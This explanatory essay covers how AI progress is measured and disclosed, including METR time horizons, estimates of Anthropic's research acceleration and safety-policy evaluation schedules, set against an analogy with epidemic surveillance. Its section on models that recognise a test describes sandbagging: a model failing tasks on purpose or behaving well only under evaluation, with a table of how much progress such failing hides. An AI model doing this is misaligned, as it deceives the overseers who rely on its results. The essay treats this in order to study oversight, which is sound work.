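Recent estimates of the horizon's doubling time are three to four months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30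 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI system improving at a constant pace would seem to speed up as its horizon passed through the easier range and slow down afterwards.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's tasks run from one second to just over 20 hours. Once a system solves most of the long tasks, it fails too few of them to pin down its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured by March. The table converts each change in the horizon into time, assuming that horizons double every four months.

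| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours | – |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours | 1.7 months |
| Allow for errors in task lengths | About 8.4 hours | 2.1 months |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours | 3 months |

The second row describes a better system, but its horizon is shorter. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, so the fitted curve slopes gently, which pushes its midpoint towards longer tasks. The third row is a rough estimate. Contractors' times and researchers' guesses are often off by a factor of three or four, and METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest.

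METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these decisions. Its published intervals, which account for that choice, often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. If horizons double every four months, an observer cannot tell whether a system has the stated horizon now, had it four months ago or will have it in four months.

METR added its warning about time horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026. The replacement tasks came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For the 196 days in between, METR's standard tasks could not reliably measure the strongest systems. At the recent pace, time horizons would have tripled in that time.

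The new set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check, which are the easiest to train a system on. The older tasks therefore came from the part of AI research where progress was fastest.

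### How late the listing of Claude Mythos Preview came

According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026 about their output with Claude Mythos Preview, so they were already using the model. METR evaluated an early version the same month and added it to its public list on 8 May.

METR listed the model 38 to 68 days after testing it, depending on when in March the test took place. An evaluation takes METR one to two weeks or more, because its staff have to set up access, restart failed runs and check by hand whether the model cheated. That explains only part of the wait. METR publishes a horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, so a company's release schedule can also delay a result.

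If horizons double every four months, they grow 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold in 38 to 68 days, which is a modest loss for a single model. The delay would be longer if counted from Anthropic's first use of the model. The public list also omits models that companies use only internally, and in early September it still had no horizon for the released models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR asks readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

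### What companies measure about their own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Going from 1% to 26% takes 4.7 doublings, so the share doubled at least every five and a half weeks on average. That pace cannot last, because fewer than two more doublings would take the share to 100%. The index is sensitive while AI leads little of the research, but it will barely move once AI leads most of it. It also doesn't measure how fast the research advances. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so any blind spot in those models would affect the index.

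Staff polls are quicker. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into them, and a person who works 12 times as fast does not make the whole company 12 times as fast. By comparison, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

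OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

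Data on real work may show slower progress than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares OpenAI's figures for its internal tasks with extrapolations of METR's chart. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers favouring tasks with a clear pass or fail, while real research is messier. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed, so his argument provides little evidence about Anthropic, the company with the strongest reported acceleration.

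### Confirming a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Its threshold for AI research automation is met if AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. To apply this threshold, Anthropic has to establish that progress has doubled in speed, that AI is the reason, and that the change is lasting.

Analysts can detect a change in speed only as scores accumulate. Suppose a company's scores on a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year, and the pace has just doubled to 30. The company finishes one model a month, and each model's score typically lands 3 points above or below the trend. The table shows how precisely an analyst could estimate the new pace by fitting a straight line to only the scores since the change.

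| Months since the change | 95% range for the new pace, as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| 3 | From a decline to 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 12 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

After six months, the scores are still consistent with no acceleration. Testing four times as many models would shorten the wait for a given precision by only a little over a third, because precision depends more on the length of the record than on the number of scores. No amount of testing can show in advance that the change will last, because a temporary spurt looks the same as a lasting acceleration until it fades.

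METR had twelve months of scores when it studied, from inside Anthropic, whether the company's models were improving faster. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of improvement had doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

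Anthropic reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, some of which finished training only between July and October. Anyone working from public models would have seen a weaker acceleration and seen it later.

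METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The total would have to reach 2.25 before AI's part amounted to a doubling. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018–2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. This evidence leaves it uncertain whether Anthropic has crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has.

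Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty in August. In its public Risk Report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how wide its margin of error was. As METR suggested, "roughly two" would have been more informative.

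METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models were low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

### How often safety policies require an assessment

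The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, required new evaluations whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. The 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month limit with a second trigger: six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training.

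The two triggers in the 2024 version are reached at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together they multiply effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes a little over six months. Between assessments six months apart, horizons grew 1.8-fold when they doubled every seven months, and they grow 2.8-fold with a four-month doubling time.

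Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies on Risk Reports, which assess the company's models as of a given date. The table compares how long several measurements took to become public.

| Measurement | State it describes | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon for Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 8 May | 38 to 68 days |
| Anthropic's index of AI-led research | August 2026 | 17 September | 17 to 47 days |
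| METR's review of the Risk Report | 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 113 days |
| METR's assessment at Anthropic | 29 October 2026 | 5 November | 7 days |

METR's assessment at Anthropic has the shortest delay, but METR needed 11 weeks of work and a year of scores before writing it. The index is quick because it records a current share and does not need a trend.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during a training run. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Their thresholds for AI research are harder to measure than Anthropic's. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it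 has the same effect as giving each of the company's researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Applying this threshold requires judging individual productivity, which staff polls measure poorly.

### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation and people's ability to oversee it. The paper rates how easily companies could collect each one and how sensitive the results would be. The table gives the ratings for six of the metrics.

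| Metric | Ease of collecting | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
| Staff views on productivity | High | Low |
| Share of research spending that goes on compute | High | Moderate |
| Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

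Companies already publish versions of two measures, tests of AI systems working alone and staff estimates of how much AI helps them. These are the least useful measures for outsiders trying to judge how much research AI does, because the tests leave out how people use the systems and staff may misjudge their own gains. Publishing how a company divides its compute would show directly whether it was devoting more to running AI researchers, but would also reveal its strategy to competitors.

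Most of the 14 metrics are lagging indicators, which show automation that has already happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also warn that automating the last bottleneck, such as choosing the research direction, could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the numbers that their own estimates lacked. The most important are the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, the shares of research spending that go to staff, experiments and running AI systems, and direct measures of how much AI contributes to technical advances. They need the spending shares because they calculate the growth of research effort as an average, weighted by spending:

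g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Here S is an input's share of research spending and g is its growth rate. The subscripts L, E and K stand for human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. For S_K, they found no data.

The missing number could raise the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration by about a third. The 15% threshold assumes that research effort triples each year. If the use of AI systems for research grows tenfold a year while the other inputs triple, the threshold rises to about 17% when AI use takes 10% of research spending, and to about 20% when it takes 30%.

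Companies could collect some of the requested evidence cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The answers would give a rough idea of whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research. Randomised trials, in which some teams get more staff or compute than others, would give better evidence but cost far more. In a separate note, two of the paper's co-authors at METR say AI companies released a lot of useful data over the preceding six months, but think the companies could release much more.

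Laws require little disclosure of how much AI speeds up AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company can comply by describing its procedures, without stating how much of its research is done by AI or how much faster its models are improving. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which does not show how a company uses its models in research.

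### Why companies disclose so little

Anthropic gave METR far more access than outsiders usually get, but kept the right to remove non-public information from the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers cannot check how that evidence supports the conclusions.

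Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. His argument is strong for specific research methods but weaker for totals such as the share of spending used to run AI systems, which would help a competitor less.

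Companies also have reasons unrelated to safety for withholding information. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND list competition and fear of regulatory or reputational consequences. They call this a collective action problem, since a company that reports alone is exposed to these risks while its rivals stay silent, and they suggest industry-wide commitments or information-sharing agreements that governments help arrange. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention, and recommend that independent organisations corroborate the figures. For the most sensitive figures, they propose confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. A total would hide which company was accelerating, and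 would take longer to appear because every company would have to report first.

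## What epidemic surveillance teaches about assessing AI, and where the comparison fails

Several people who follow AI closely have compared its progress with the early spread of COVID-19. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made the comparison in September 2025 in response to claims that AI progress was stalling. He argued that extrapolation made the scale of the pandemic obvious long before most politicians and journalists recognised it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, the philosopher William MacAskill said he thinks that people who worked out how infections would grow in early 2020 forecast better than those who expected the world to keep changing at its usual pace. He sees the same pattern in solar power and AI, though he has tested it only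 informally.

The comparison reached a mass audience in February 2026 through "Something Big Is Happening", an essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer that opens by recalling February 2020. X counted 75 million views of it, according to Read's *A.I.'s pandemic moment*.

The forecasting record from 2020 is mixed. In a survey described by UnHerd, experts' average prediction for the number of COVID-19 cases was 20,000. The true figure was 122,653, a gap of about eight days' growth if cases double every three days. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, did better on the three questions they had answered by then. MacAskill acknowledges that superforecasters do not share many of his views on AI, so their success in 2020 counts slightly against those views.

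It is also unclear whether people who favor extrapolation were early to warn about covid-19. LessWrong is an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. According to *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?*, worried posts there began weeks after a former CDC director had publicly called containment "increasingly unlikely". According to *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, people who did expect a pandemic often underestimated how strongly countries would react. In spring 2020, infections stopped growing because people cut their contacts, long before most of them had caught the virus. AI could also provoke a strong reaction. MacAskill considers deliberate restriction, perhaps through many small rules, the strongest reason to expect slower AI progress.

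### Whether growth levels off

A common objection is that epidemics grow exponentially only for a while. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, points out that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve, because a virus eventually runs out of people to infect. If M is the limit, the number of infections N grows at the rate

dN/dt = k × N × (1 − N/M)

Growth proceeds at 99% of its full rate at 1% of the limit, at 90% at a tenth of the limit, and at 50% at half the limit. When doctors noticed the Wuhan outbreak, about 3,400 of roughly 11 million people had been infected, or 0.03%, so the limit made no practical difference to the harm caused by the delay in detecting it.

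Nobody knows the limit for AI. Coogan thinks it has plenty of room to grow, since it uses a tiny share of the energy that people could in principle capture. He expects a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust, and he expects the effects to vary between jobs.

Ge and colleagues argue that time horizons may soon flatten. They also analyze a simplified case in which several S-curves, identical except for their timing, are multiplied together. They prove that the product grows exponentially at first and that its growth rate falls by one step each time a curve passes its turning point. With two curves, the doubling time should therefore double after the first turning point, and growth should stop after the second. Measured time horizons instead began doubling faster around the time when Ge and colleagues estimate that basic abilities passed a turning point. Their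 fitted model can still match the data because it lets reasoning improve at a different speed from basic abilities. But its forecast depends on when reasoning levels off, which is hard to tell from early data.

Scott Alexander replied to them in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), whose title refers to S-curves. He accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that it need not end when somebody analyses it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for growth in solar power, but both trends continued. The next AI model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis was far above their curve. Alexander also mentions a trend that did stop, the rise in the air speed record, so his examples do not show how often such predictions are right.

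When the cause of a trend is a mystery, Alexander proposes assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Under the distribution he uses, a trend that has run for a years ends within the next t years with probability

t / (a + t)

He dates rapid AI progress from 2019, so a is seven years and the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Counting instead from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model about 20 months before he wrote, raises the chance to 55%. The chance of an end within six months is 7% counting from 2019 and 23% counting from 2024, so an evaluator planning the next test should usually expect growth to continue until then.

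Epidemiologists do not have to rely on such rules, because they know why infections grow and what stops them. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* endorses MacAskill's comparison but acknowledges that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for COVID-19.

### The delays measured in doublings

Dividing a delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings during the delay, which allows epidemics and AI capability to be compared. For AI's time horizons, the table uses a doubling time of 4 months and another of 89 days, which is METR's estimate for the period since 2024.

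| Case | Doubling time | Delay in doublings | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 60 days | 3 days | 20 | 1,000,000-fold |
| COVID-19 in Seattle, 26 days | 3.4 days | 7.6 | 200-fold |
| AI, 60 days | 4 months | 0.5 | 1.4-fold |
| AI, 60 days | 89 days | 0.7 | 1.6-fold |
| AI, six months | 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| AI, six months | 89 days | 2.1 | 4.1-fold |

The AI figures are simple arithmetic on time horizons, which do not measure harm, and they are not published estimates of risk. The 60-day COVID-19 figure holds only if nothing slows the virus in that time.

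A delay that is disastrous with a fast virus therefore puts AI evaluators less than one doubling behind. Evaluators would have to miss all progress for 22 to 30 months to fall as many doublings behind as health officials did in Seattle.

AI's growth is closer to that of a slow epidemic. Its doubling time falls between that of COVID-19 and that of HIV, which took more than three and a half years to double in the model of Liu and colleagues. A more sensitive test helps more when growth is slow, because halving the detection threshold gains one doubling time, which is three or four months for AI and only three days for COVID-19. But analysts need a year of scores to confirm that AI progress has doubled in speed, and time horizons double three or four times in that year.

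All of this assumes that doubling takes months. *Hinges and crises* considers COVID-19 a useful comparison for a gradual acceleration that governments struggle to understand but can still influence. The comparison is much less useful for an acceleration that takes hours, because no human institution could respond in time.

### How the surveillance lessons apply

Wastewater plants should test more often when a pathogen spreads faster, and the same reasoning applies to AI. When time horizons doubled every seven months, they grew 1.8-fold between assessments six months apart. To keep growth between assessments at that level, companies would now have to test every 3.4 months if the doubling time is 4 months, or every 2.5 months if it is 89 days. The formula that balances the cost of samples against the cost of outbreaks allows longer intervals, because the best testing frequency rises only with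 the square root of the growth rate. For a 4-month doubling time, it gives an interval of about 4.5 months. Both calculations assume steady growth. If growth accelerates, any fixed interval eventually becomes too long, so tying the next assessment to measured progress is safer than following a fixed schedule.

AI evaluators face a milder form of the problem that Britain's advisers had in March 2020, when a wrong doubling time distorted estimates from old data. If evaluators update a result that is 113 days old, as METR's review of Anthropic's report was at publication, they would estimate that time horizons had grown 1.9-fold with a 4-month doubling time and 1.4-fold with a 7-month one. That difference is smaller than METR's usual margin of error for a single time horizon. The doubling time matters much more for plans that look further ahead, since two years of growth would be 64-fold at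 the faster rate and 11-fold at the slower one.

Preparing a response before the alarm may matter more for AI than for a virus, even though each day of delay allows less growth. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argues that faster technological progress would not speed up human decision-making. If a century of progress happened in ten years, the 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would shrink to a little over one. At a 4-month doubling time, deliberating for a month allows only 1.2-fold growth, but taking two years to pass a law allows 64-fold growth.

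In *What will March 2020 for AI look like?*, a talk followed by audience discussion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024) credited the success of Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, to economists who had worked out in 2004 how governments could guarantee companies a market for vaccines. Few people in the discussion disputed the value of such preparation, but they disagreed about what to prepare. Patel suggested that pausing AI would only postpone the problem, as China's strict controls postponed COVID-19, and that research on making AI safe was the equivalent of a vaccine. An audience member replied that governments should at least be able to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency, whether or not anyone wants a pause today. This reply is strong because building that ability does not commit anyone to using it.

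Health authorities can pair a sensitive signal, such as wastewater, with a specific one, such as hospital tests. The equivalents for AI are quick staff polls about productivity and slower measurements of how fast a company's models improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Staff would report large gains 90% of the time if it had begun and 30% of the time if it had not. Measurements would show acceleration 60% of the time if it had begun and 5% of the time if it had not. Large reported gains would then raise the probability to 25%, and a measured acceleration as well would raise it to 80%.

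That calculation assumes the two signals go wrong for unrelated reasons. Wastewater samples and hospital tests mostly do, but an AI company's measurements often depend on the same staff, models and assumptions. If a misleading staff survey raised the chance of a misleading measurement from 5% to 40%, both signals together would give a probability of only 33%. Pairing signals therefore helps in assessing AI mainly when someone outside the company produces one of them.

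Staging the response, as officials could have done in 1976, also suits AI, but with a longer wait for evidence. The earlier calculation compared acting at once with waiting one doubling time to see whether an outbreak grew. If confirmation takes a year and harm doubles every four months, waiting multiplies the harm eightfold. Acting now is then cheaper when

p > A / (A + 7H)

where p is the probability of growth, A is the cost of acting and H is the harm that follows even a prompt response. If A and H are equal, the threshold falls from 50% to 12.5%. This supports cheap steps on weak evidence, such as more frequent tests and tighter limits on who can use a new model inside the company. A company can undo those steps later. It cannot undo the publication of a model that anyone can download, so it should require the strongest evidence of safety before that.

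### What a missed capability would cost

How much a delay matters also depends on how growth continues. The next table compares how a time horizon changes over six months without an assessment. In each case the horizon initially doubles every 4 months or, where growth has a limit, would do so far below that limit. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, close to the pattern in Chan and colleagues' model of fully automated research.

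| Path of growth | Growth in six months |
|---|---|
| Steady | 2.8-fold |
| Accelerating, delay begins at once | 3.2-fold |
| Accelerating, delay begins after seven months | 14-fold |
| Bounded, starting at 10% of the limit | 2.4-fold |
| Bounded, starting at 50% of the limit | 1.5-fold |
| Bounded, starting at 80% of the limit | 1.1-fold |

Under steady growth, capability increases by the same factor each time an assessment is missed, so evaluators can plan for it. When acceleration has just begun, the increase is hardly different, so evaluators could keep their usual schedule for months without noticing that it had become inadequate. Near a limit, a late assessment misses little further growth, but the capability is still there, and if it is dangerous, finding it late may do as much harm as before.

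Bounded growth can also include a sudden jump. MacAskill says that his colleague Tom Davidson gives only even odds that better software will keep improving itself. If it doesn't, automation might still bring a few years' progress in one year before the speedup ended. If it brought three years' progress, a six-month detection delay during the jump would leave 18 months of ordinary progress undetected, which is 4.5 doublings at the present pace, or 23-fold growth.

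### Capability has no natural count

An epidemic can be measured in infected people, a unit that is the same whoever does the counting, but AI capability has no such unit. Patel made this objection in his talk, saying that whether AI grows exponentially depends on what people put on the vertical axis.

A better benchmark would not necessarily show how fast AI capability doubles, because a quantity can double only if its scale has a meaningful zero. In Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data, the scale for how difficult a task is for AI has no fixed zero or unit, so stretching or shifting it does not change any prediction. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation. If it rises by 15 points a year, a six-month delay misses 7.5 points, but the index alone does not show whether that is a lot. METR's time horizon can double because it is measured in human working time, which has a zero,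 but tenfold increases from different starting lengths still do not represent equal progress.

Admirers of METR's chart have compared it with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Fithian points out that the Keeling Curve shows a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that better methods can change.

Measuring delay in months avoids part of the difficulty, because an evaluator who is six months late has missed six months of progress whatever scale is used. But someone still has to judge how much that progress matters, and the growth factors in the tables above cannot determine that.

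### Developers drive the growth

A virus spreads without anyone planning it, but AI improves because companies pay for research. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón makes the related point that COVID-19 was "indifferent to human institutions", while markets, regulation, liability and slow purchasing decisions stand between AI and its effects. This applies well to the use of AI across the economy, but less well to AI research automation, because a company's own staff can use a new model months before any customer can buy it.

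Developers also see capability growth before anyone else does. In an epidemic, surveillance has to find infections that nobody knows about, but much of what outside evaluators want to know about AI is already in company records. Part of their delay therefore comes from waiting for companies to disclose it, and a reporting requirement could shorten that wait more easily than a better test could.

Developers also have more reason than health ministries to conceal what they see. Concealment can hamper disease surveillance too, but health ministries seldom depend on a disease for revenue. A country gains nothing from having an Ebola outbreak, as Patel noted, but it may expect large benefits from having the most advanced AI. An audience member at his talk suggested that companies might release AI in small steps to keep the public from reacting.

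Finally, and most hopefully, a company can stop its own research, whereas a health authority cannot simply stop a virus. But a company that stops alone halts only its own progress, and each company may expect its rivals to continue. Being able to stop shortens the response delay only if the company has decided in advance when to do so.

### Copies and methods persist

People are infectious for only days or weeks, so an outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average (R below 1). If a lockdown halves infections every ten days, there are about a seventh as many after four weeks. A four-week halt in AI research, by contrast, leaves capability where it was, and research can resume from there.

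A trained model's capability is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them. Isolating 99% of infected people cuts an outbreak a hundredfold, which delays a virus that doubles every 3 days by about 20 days. Deleting 99% of the copies of a model has no lasting effect if someone who wants to use it still has one. Patel compared a leak of a powerful model's weights to the errors of January 2020, because it could start a race in which nobody felt able to take precautions. Knowledge of training methods persists too, and a rival that learns how a company trained its model can train its own.

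A copied AI model is hard to eliminate, but it does little harm on a disk. Running many copies takes a lot of hardware, which governments can find and regulate more easily than files. A company can also withdraw or delete a model whose weights never left its own computers. COVID-19 never went away, while health workers have repeatedly contained Ebola, so the chance of containing a virus depends on the pathogen. For AI, it depends heavily on the security measures a company takes before anyone detects a dangerous capability.

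### Harm need not follow capability

If one infected person in a hundred dies, doubling infections roughly doubles deaths, at least until hospitals fill up. No such ratio connects an AI system's time horizon with harm, because the system may be harmless until it can complete some dangerous task from start to finish.

Suppose that the task takes a skilled person 40 hours. A system with a 16-hour horizon is 1.3 doublings short of it, which is about five months at a 4-month doubling time, so an assessment six months later would come too late. A system with a 2-hour horizon is 4.3 doublings short, or about 17 months, and the same six-month delay would cost nothing. The growth factor during the delay is 2.8 in both cases. (The 40 hours are invented, and a 50% success rate may be more or less than a dangerous task requires.)

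British modellers asked how many doublings remained before London ran out of intensive care beds. Evaluators could ask how many remain before AI can perform a dangerous task, but they would need to know what level of capability the task requires, which is much harder to determine than the number of beds.

Better AI may also reduce harm by strengthening defences. MacAskill accepts that people could direct AI labour towards defensive technology first. He is only partly reassured, because attack seems far easier than defence for some weapons, especially biological ones.

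### Models that recognise a test

A virus in a wastewater sample does not change because a laboratory is looking for it, but an AI model may infer from the form of a task that it is being evaluated and then behave differently. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. The model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or follow the rules in a test of its conduct and break them elsewhere.

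A model can hide much of its progress by deliberately failing a small share of tasks. If it fails a fixed share of the tasks it could have solved, then under METR's formula with the earlier slope of 0.6, the task length at which its success rate reaches 50% falls as follows.

| Share of solvable tasks it fails on purpose | Measured horizon, as a share of the true one | Progress hidden, at a 4-month doubling time |
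|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 2 months |
| 20% | 43% | 5 months |

More frequent testing can shorten an ordinary detection delay, but it does not solve this problem because every test has the same bias. If the bias stays constant, evaluators can still measure the speed of progress correctly while getting the level wrong. If models become better at recognising tests, progress will seem to slow when it has not.

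Evaluators can check test results against a model's ordinary work. If a model does badly in tests but solves similar problems for the company's researchers every day, comparing the two would reveal the discrepancy. Evaluators can also draw test tasks from real work, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Neither method would catch a model that also holds back at work, but such a model would contribute less to research.

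People respond to disease surveillance too. Someone who would lose wages by staying at home may avoid a COVID-19 test, and governments sometimes suppress bad figures. Epidemiologists work around this by using sources that need no cooperation, such as sewage. Records of a company's computing use could serve a similar purpose for AI, though they show how much research it may be doing, not what its models can do.

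### Alarms that nobody can settle

By the winter of 1976–77 it was clear that swine flu had not spread. We may never know as clearly whether an alarm about AI was right. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read argues that large social changes such as deindustrialisation and the internet brought "no day of judgment or final settling of accounts". Enthusiasts and sceptics of AI both expect events to prove them right, but he thinks this may not happen for either group.

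Responding to an alarm can also make it harder to tell whether the alarm was justified. If a company tightens its safeguards and nothing bad happens, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards may have worked. Health authorities face the same ambiguity, but they can compare places that responded with places that did not, and blood tests can later show how far a virus spread. Comparisons between leading AI companies are much weaker because there are only a few of them and the same advances affect them all.

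Without settled cases, nobody can calculate how often alarms about AI are false. A hospital can choose how many false alarms to accept because it has a long record of ordinary days, but an AI evaluator has to choose a detection threshold without one. Critics can then treat each unresolved alarm as evidence that the threshold is too low. Patel warned in his talk that governments that take early warnings seriously will also attract cranks, and that before the event it is hard to tell them from people who are right.

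Evaluators can make some warnings easier to check by separating claims about growth from claims about harm. A claim about growth can include a date and a number. Ge and colleagues' curve, for example, was precise enough for the next model's results to contradict it. An evaluator who warns that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before can state what scores a year later would show that the warning was wrong. Claims about harm are harder to test this way, because a dangerous capability may exist for years before anyone uses it.
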